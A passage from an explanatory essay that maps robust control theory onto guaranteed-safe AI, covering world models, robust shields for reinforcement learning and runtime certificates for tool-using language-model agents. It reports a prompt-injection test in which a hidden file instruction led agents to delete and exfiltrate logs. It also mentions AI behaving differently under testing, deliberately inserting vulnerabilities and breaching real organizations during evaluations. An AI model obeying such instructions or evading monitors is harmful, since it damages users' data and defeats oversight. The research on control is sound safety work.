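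Robust control has no such decay. The plant of Rohrs and colleagues always differs from its nominal model, but the loop with k = 5 remains stable forever because the error bound covers the difference. The quantity ε instead measures the chance that reality leaves the set. A wider set makes ε smaller and the guarantee more conservative.

### Robust control and guaranteed safe AI, part by part

| Robust control | Guaranteed safe AI |
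|---|---|
| Nominal model and uncertainty set | World model that returns a set of distributions |
| Assumption that the plant is in the set | Assumption that the world model overapproximates the real effects |
| Stability or a performance limit | Safety specification |
| Controller | AI system, or the part of it that chooses actions |
| Lyapunov function or upper bound on μ | Proof that the verifier checks |
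| Rejected safe designs | Rejected safe actions |
| Run-time monitor and simple controller | Run-time monitor and backup system |

The last row addresses a weakness described in the previous section, that a backup built on the same false model as the main controller could fail along with it. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, the backup has to meet a smaller specification under weaker assumptions about the road. They also note that switching off the AI is not always safe, since a moving car still needs a controller.

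In the third row, harm is harder to specify than stability. Stability can be defined in one sentence, but what counts as "harm" depends on context, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues think narrower specifications are feasible sooner, such as a login that nobody can pass without the right credentials.

A more basic obstacle, according to *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), is that control theory analyses explicit equations, whereas a trained network represents a system only implicitly. Engineers therefore can't simply apply the same analysis to the network. The paper proposes new general definitions of stability and robustness for data-based systems, which would later be made specific to each kind of AI.

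### What has no counterpart

The small-gain test and the ν-gap both measure how far apart two models are in a way that predicts whether a controller for one will work on the other. The closest equivalent for a world model with finitely many states is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities it assigns to each possible next state and the true ones. If this sum is at most η in every state, the risk of harm over n steps changes by at most nη/2. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the limit is 5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The measure also treats all errors alike, although some matter far more than others. In the example loop at k = 5, a large error at high frequencies does no harm. In an open-ended environment, engineers would first have to agree on a list of states, and the measure can't detect a difference that the list leaves out.

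Control engineers reduce loop gain at high frequencies, where their models are least accurate. Errors in a model of an AI agent's effects are not concentrated in the fast ones in this way. Deleting a database takes full effect in one step, while a change in what people believe may take years, and a model can be wrong about both. Engineers could imitate low gain by allowing only small or reversible actions, so that errors show up before much damage is done, but they would still need to know which actions are reversible.

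Because the example loop is linear, one test at a low gain is enough to find its stability limit. No similar rule predicts how a more capable AI system will behave from tests on a weaker one. Engineers also can't rerun an economy as they can rerun software in a sandbox. Dalrymple and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an AI system might respond differently because somebody is testing it, which a servo motor doesn't do.

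A plant's equations stay the same whichever controller is connected, but people and attackers change their behaviour in response to a system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, which would invalidate a safety record from the first million miles. Bajcsy and Fisac treat the AI system and its user as one feedback loop. In their example, a chatbot tells a child to heat food in a bowl, and the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The safer answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl, but a model in which the child might do anything after reading the answer would rule that one out too.

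Control engineers have met the last problem as well, when the Gripen's pilots flew differently from what its developers had assumed.

### Would a conservative model permit anything?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex for an adequate model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but not false. Second, many scenarios in which people lose control of AI assume that the AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate prediction is possible. Third, every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

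The second reply is the weakest, because an AI system might predict the world well even if nobody can extract a model from it that people can audit and a verifier can use. The third is correct, but an explicit assumption helps only if somebody can check it and does. The X-43A's engineers had written down their models, which let investigators find the errors after the accident, but nobody had tested the models well enough beforehand.

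In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, one commenter made a more specific objection. An AI system that writes code might introduce a vulnerability that nobody knows about yet. If the world model can't distinguish such code from safe code, it has to treat every program as possibly dangerous, and none can run. Making the model more conservative doesn't help, because permitting useful work requires a model that can detect vulnerabilities. The commenter thought this would take nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has.

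The same thing happens when the model estimates probabilities. If one program in 1,000 contains a hidden vulnerability and the model can't distinguish it from the others, it assigns every program a 0.1% risk. A risk limit of 0.01% then blocks all of them, and a limit of 1% blocks none. If the AI system might be deliberately inserting vulnerabilities, the figure of one in 1,000 has no basis, and the worst-case risk is 100%.

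A defender of the proposal answered that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand a given earthquake without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure without a model of its users. For a specification such as "the AI never copies itself to an external computer", a fairly simple model might be enough. The critic replied that arbitrary intermediate events can influence safety variables, so predicting those variables could be as hard as predicting everything else. The proposal would also have to handle cases that existing tools for checking software and bridges can't.

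Both are right about some cases, depending on the structure of the task. For code, the system could be required to submit a proof with each program. Only code with a proof would run, so the world model would never have to judge arbitrary programs. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples, a language model has to translate programs into another language and prove that the new version is equivalent and free of specified kinds of vulnerability. The critic also accepted that such checks improve safety. Advice to a person comes with no comparable proof.

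### Learned world models that disagree

Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to produce the world model for complex environments. A trained network can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, so the model has to represent its own uncertainty. One approach keeps many models that fit the data and permits an action only if all of them, or nearly all by weight, predict that it is safe. In theory, Bayesian inference supplies the weights. Exact inference is usually too slow, but approximations exist.

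The critic in the online discussion doubted that this would help, because a handful of networks trained in the same way may share the same mistake, and a system that has to satisfy a million different models may never be able to act. The defender agreed that small ensembles don't help much in practice, but pointed out that very different models can agree on what matters. For example, someone who knows nothing about a building can't guess its floor plan but can be almost certain that it has a door.

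Shared mistakes are the more serious problem. The discussion mentions a network that was supposed to distinguish kinds of tank but learned to distinguish day from night instead. Five networks trained on the same photographs could all make this mistake and therefore agree. Airbus's 1,000 satellite models had the same limitation. Disagreement between models can reveal uncertainty about what the data show, but models can agree and still leave out something relevant.

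### Robust shields for reinforcement learning

Researchers can now calculate such guarantees for systems with a limited number of states. A Markov decision process describes a system by its states, the available actions and the probability of each next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces each probability distribution with a set of distributions, and an imaginary adversary picks the worst one at every step. The calculation resembles the Isaacs equation for reachability. It starts with a risk of 1 in the harmful states and works backwards one step at a time, using the worst distribution for each action.

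*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build shields, which block unsafe actions while a system is still learning. The shield gives the learner a budget for the probability of failure. If the budget is 10% and an action has a worst-case probability of 5% of leading to certain failure, the shield permits the action, but in the other 95% of cases the remaining budget falls to about 5.3%, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10. An ARIA grant on hardware-level safety verification funds Hamel-De le Court.

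They prove that the shield permits exactly the strategies that meet the safety requirement for all probabilities in the sets, so it is no more conservative than the sets. They get the sets by sampling each action in each state of a simulator and computing a confidence interval for each probability. With 95% confidence, the intervals contain all the true values at once.

Samples can't show that a transition never happens, so the method also assumes that the user knows either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for those that are. If an action has always led to the same next state, then at a typical confidence level, about 670 samples rule out a second outcome with a probability of at least 1%. Ruling out one with a probability of at least 0.01% takes about 67,000. Outcomes rarer than the assumed minimum can still go undetected, like the slow mode hidden by noise in the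 section on estimating error bounds.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields on two versions of each of three small problems, including a grid game and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action. With too few samples, the sets were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, and the method reported no solution. With more samples, the shields met the requirement in every problem, and the rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. A shield based only on the estimated probabilities often earned high rewards with little data, but frequently missed the safety requirement until it had plenty. This is the certainty-equivalence problem again, with discrete states. Each test used 15 episodes and three random seeds, so even 45 successes out of 45 would be consistent with a failure rate of about 6%.

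### Certificates for AI agents from their logs

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) apply robust Markov decision processes to language-model agents that call tools, for example to read or delete a file. They treat the language model as an unknown controller and its software environment as the plant.

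An engineer first picks a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. The combinations of these facts are the states. Logs of earlier runs show how often each tool call led from one state to another. The method surrounds these frequencies with a confidence set and computes an upper bound on the risk:

risk(s, k) = max over permitted actions, max over distributions q in the set, of Σ q(s′) · risk(s′, k − 1),

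where k is the number of steps left and s′ runs over the possible next states. Both the controller and the distribution take their worst values, because the agent is untrusted too. Finally, the method removes actions one at a time until the bound falls below the allowed risk. With a stated confidence in the logs, the bound then holds for every agent that the shield controls, so a company can replace the language model without computing a new certificate.

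The width of the set depends on the statistical method used to construct it. Suppose an action can only succeed or cause harm, and the logs contain 1,000 successes and no harm. With 20 state-action pairs and 95% overall confidence, the inequality that Baheri and Wei use allows a 5.8% chance of harm per use, or 45% over ten uses. The kind of interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use would allow about 0.7%, or 6.5% over ten uses. Both calculations use the same data, so a better inequality can make a shield less conservative without new measurements.

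Baheri and Wei tested the method in a grid world whose true probabilities they knew. The certified risk was 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%, and the bound held in all 200 repetitions with fresh logs. However, the shield had to forbid half of all moves. It would have forbidden only a quarter if the method could have used all the data, but the method discards surplus data to keep its statistics valid.

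Their second test was a simulated file system in which the dangerous sequences of commands never appeared in the logs:

| Shield built from the same logs | Certified risk | Harm by an adversarial controller | Actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats estimated probabilities as exact | 0 | always | 0% |
| Forbids actions seen fewer than 10 times | none given | never | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0 | never | 8.3% |
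| Robust sets | 0 | never | 4.2% |

The first row shows that a zero-risk certificate can be worthless, because the estimated model gave probability zero to everything the logs didn't contain. The last row shows that in a small, well-understood environment, a conservative model can block the dangerous actions and little else, which partly answers the objection that conservative models permit nothing.

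Baheri and Wei then tested the last shield with seven controllers: one scripted agent and six versions of small open language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In about a quarter of the episodes, a hidden instruction in a file told the agent to delete production logs and email them out. Without the shield, 0% to 84.7% of episodes ended in harm, depending on the controller. None of the 1,050 episodes with the shield did. The largest model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes, and the shield blocked each attempt at deletion. One smaller model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because, when a command was blocked, it went back and asked for the confirmation it had skipped. Since the test used one kind of attack and fairly weak models, it provides little evidence about how the shield would perform against an agent that actively searches for a way around it.

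### What these certificates assume

The certificate for tool-using agents rests on assumptions that Baheri and Wei list:

- The chosen facts contain everything about the past that affects the next step.
- Harm is permanent.
- The agent can always stop safely.
- The environment responds in the same way to every agent.
- For each tool call, the engineer knows all the possible outcomes, though not their probabilities.

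The fourth assumption excludes surroundings that adapt to the agent, and the third excludes most vehicles.

For violations of the first assumption, Baheri and Wei allow a tolerance η, which they compare to a bound on unmodeled dynamics. If the past can change the next-step probabilities by at most η in total, the bound on the risk rises by at most nη/2 over n steps. They test the assumption by checking whether earlier states help to predict the next one. The test found no violation with the full list of facts, and it detected one after they deleted the fact about confirmation. But it can't show that η is small enough. In the grid, the certificate bounds the risk at 7.2% and the limit is 10%, so over 16 steps η would have to be below 0.0035 for this formula to keep the risk within the limit. The measured value was 0.14, and randomly shuffled data produced values of up to about 0.17. Baheri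 and Wei write that the test can refute a set of facts but never certify one, as Smith and Doyle had said about model validation more than thirty years earlier.

In the file-system test, the safety guarantee depends mostly on the list of possible outcomes. With 4,000 observations, the confidence set allows a chance of roughly 3% for any outcome that is on the list but absent from the data. The certified risk can therefore be zero mainly because the list excludes harm after the permitted commands. Baheri and Wei warn that leaving out one real outcome breaks the guarantee, though a longer list is always safe. If writing a file could trigger an unknown vulnerability, the list would have to include harm after every write, and the shield would block the task it was meant to allow.

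Lists of this kind have already been wrong in practice. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during security evaluations. The evaluators had assumed the test environments were isolated, but they were connected to the internet. A world model built on that assumption would have left out every outcome on an outside network, and logs from agents that never tried to connect would not have revealed the omission.
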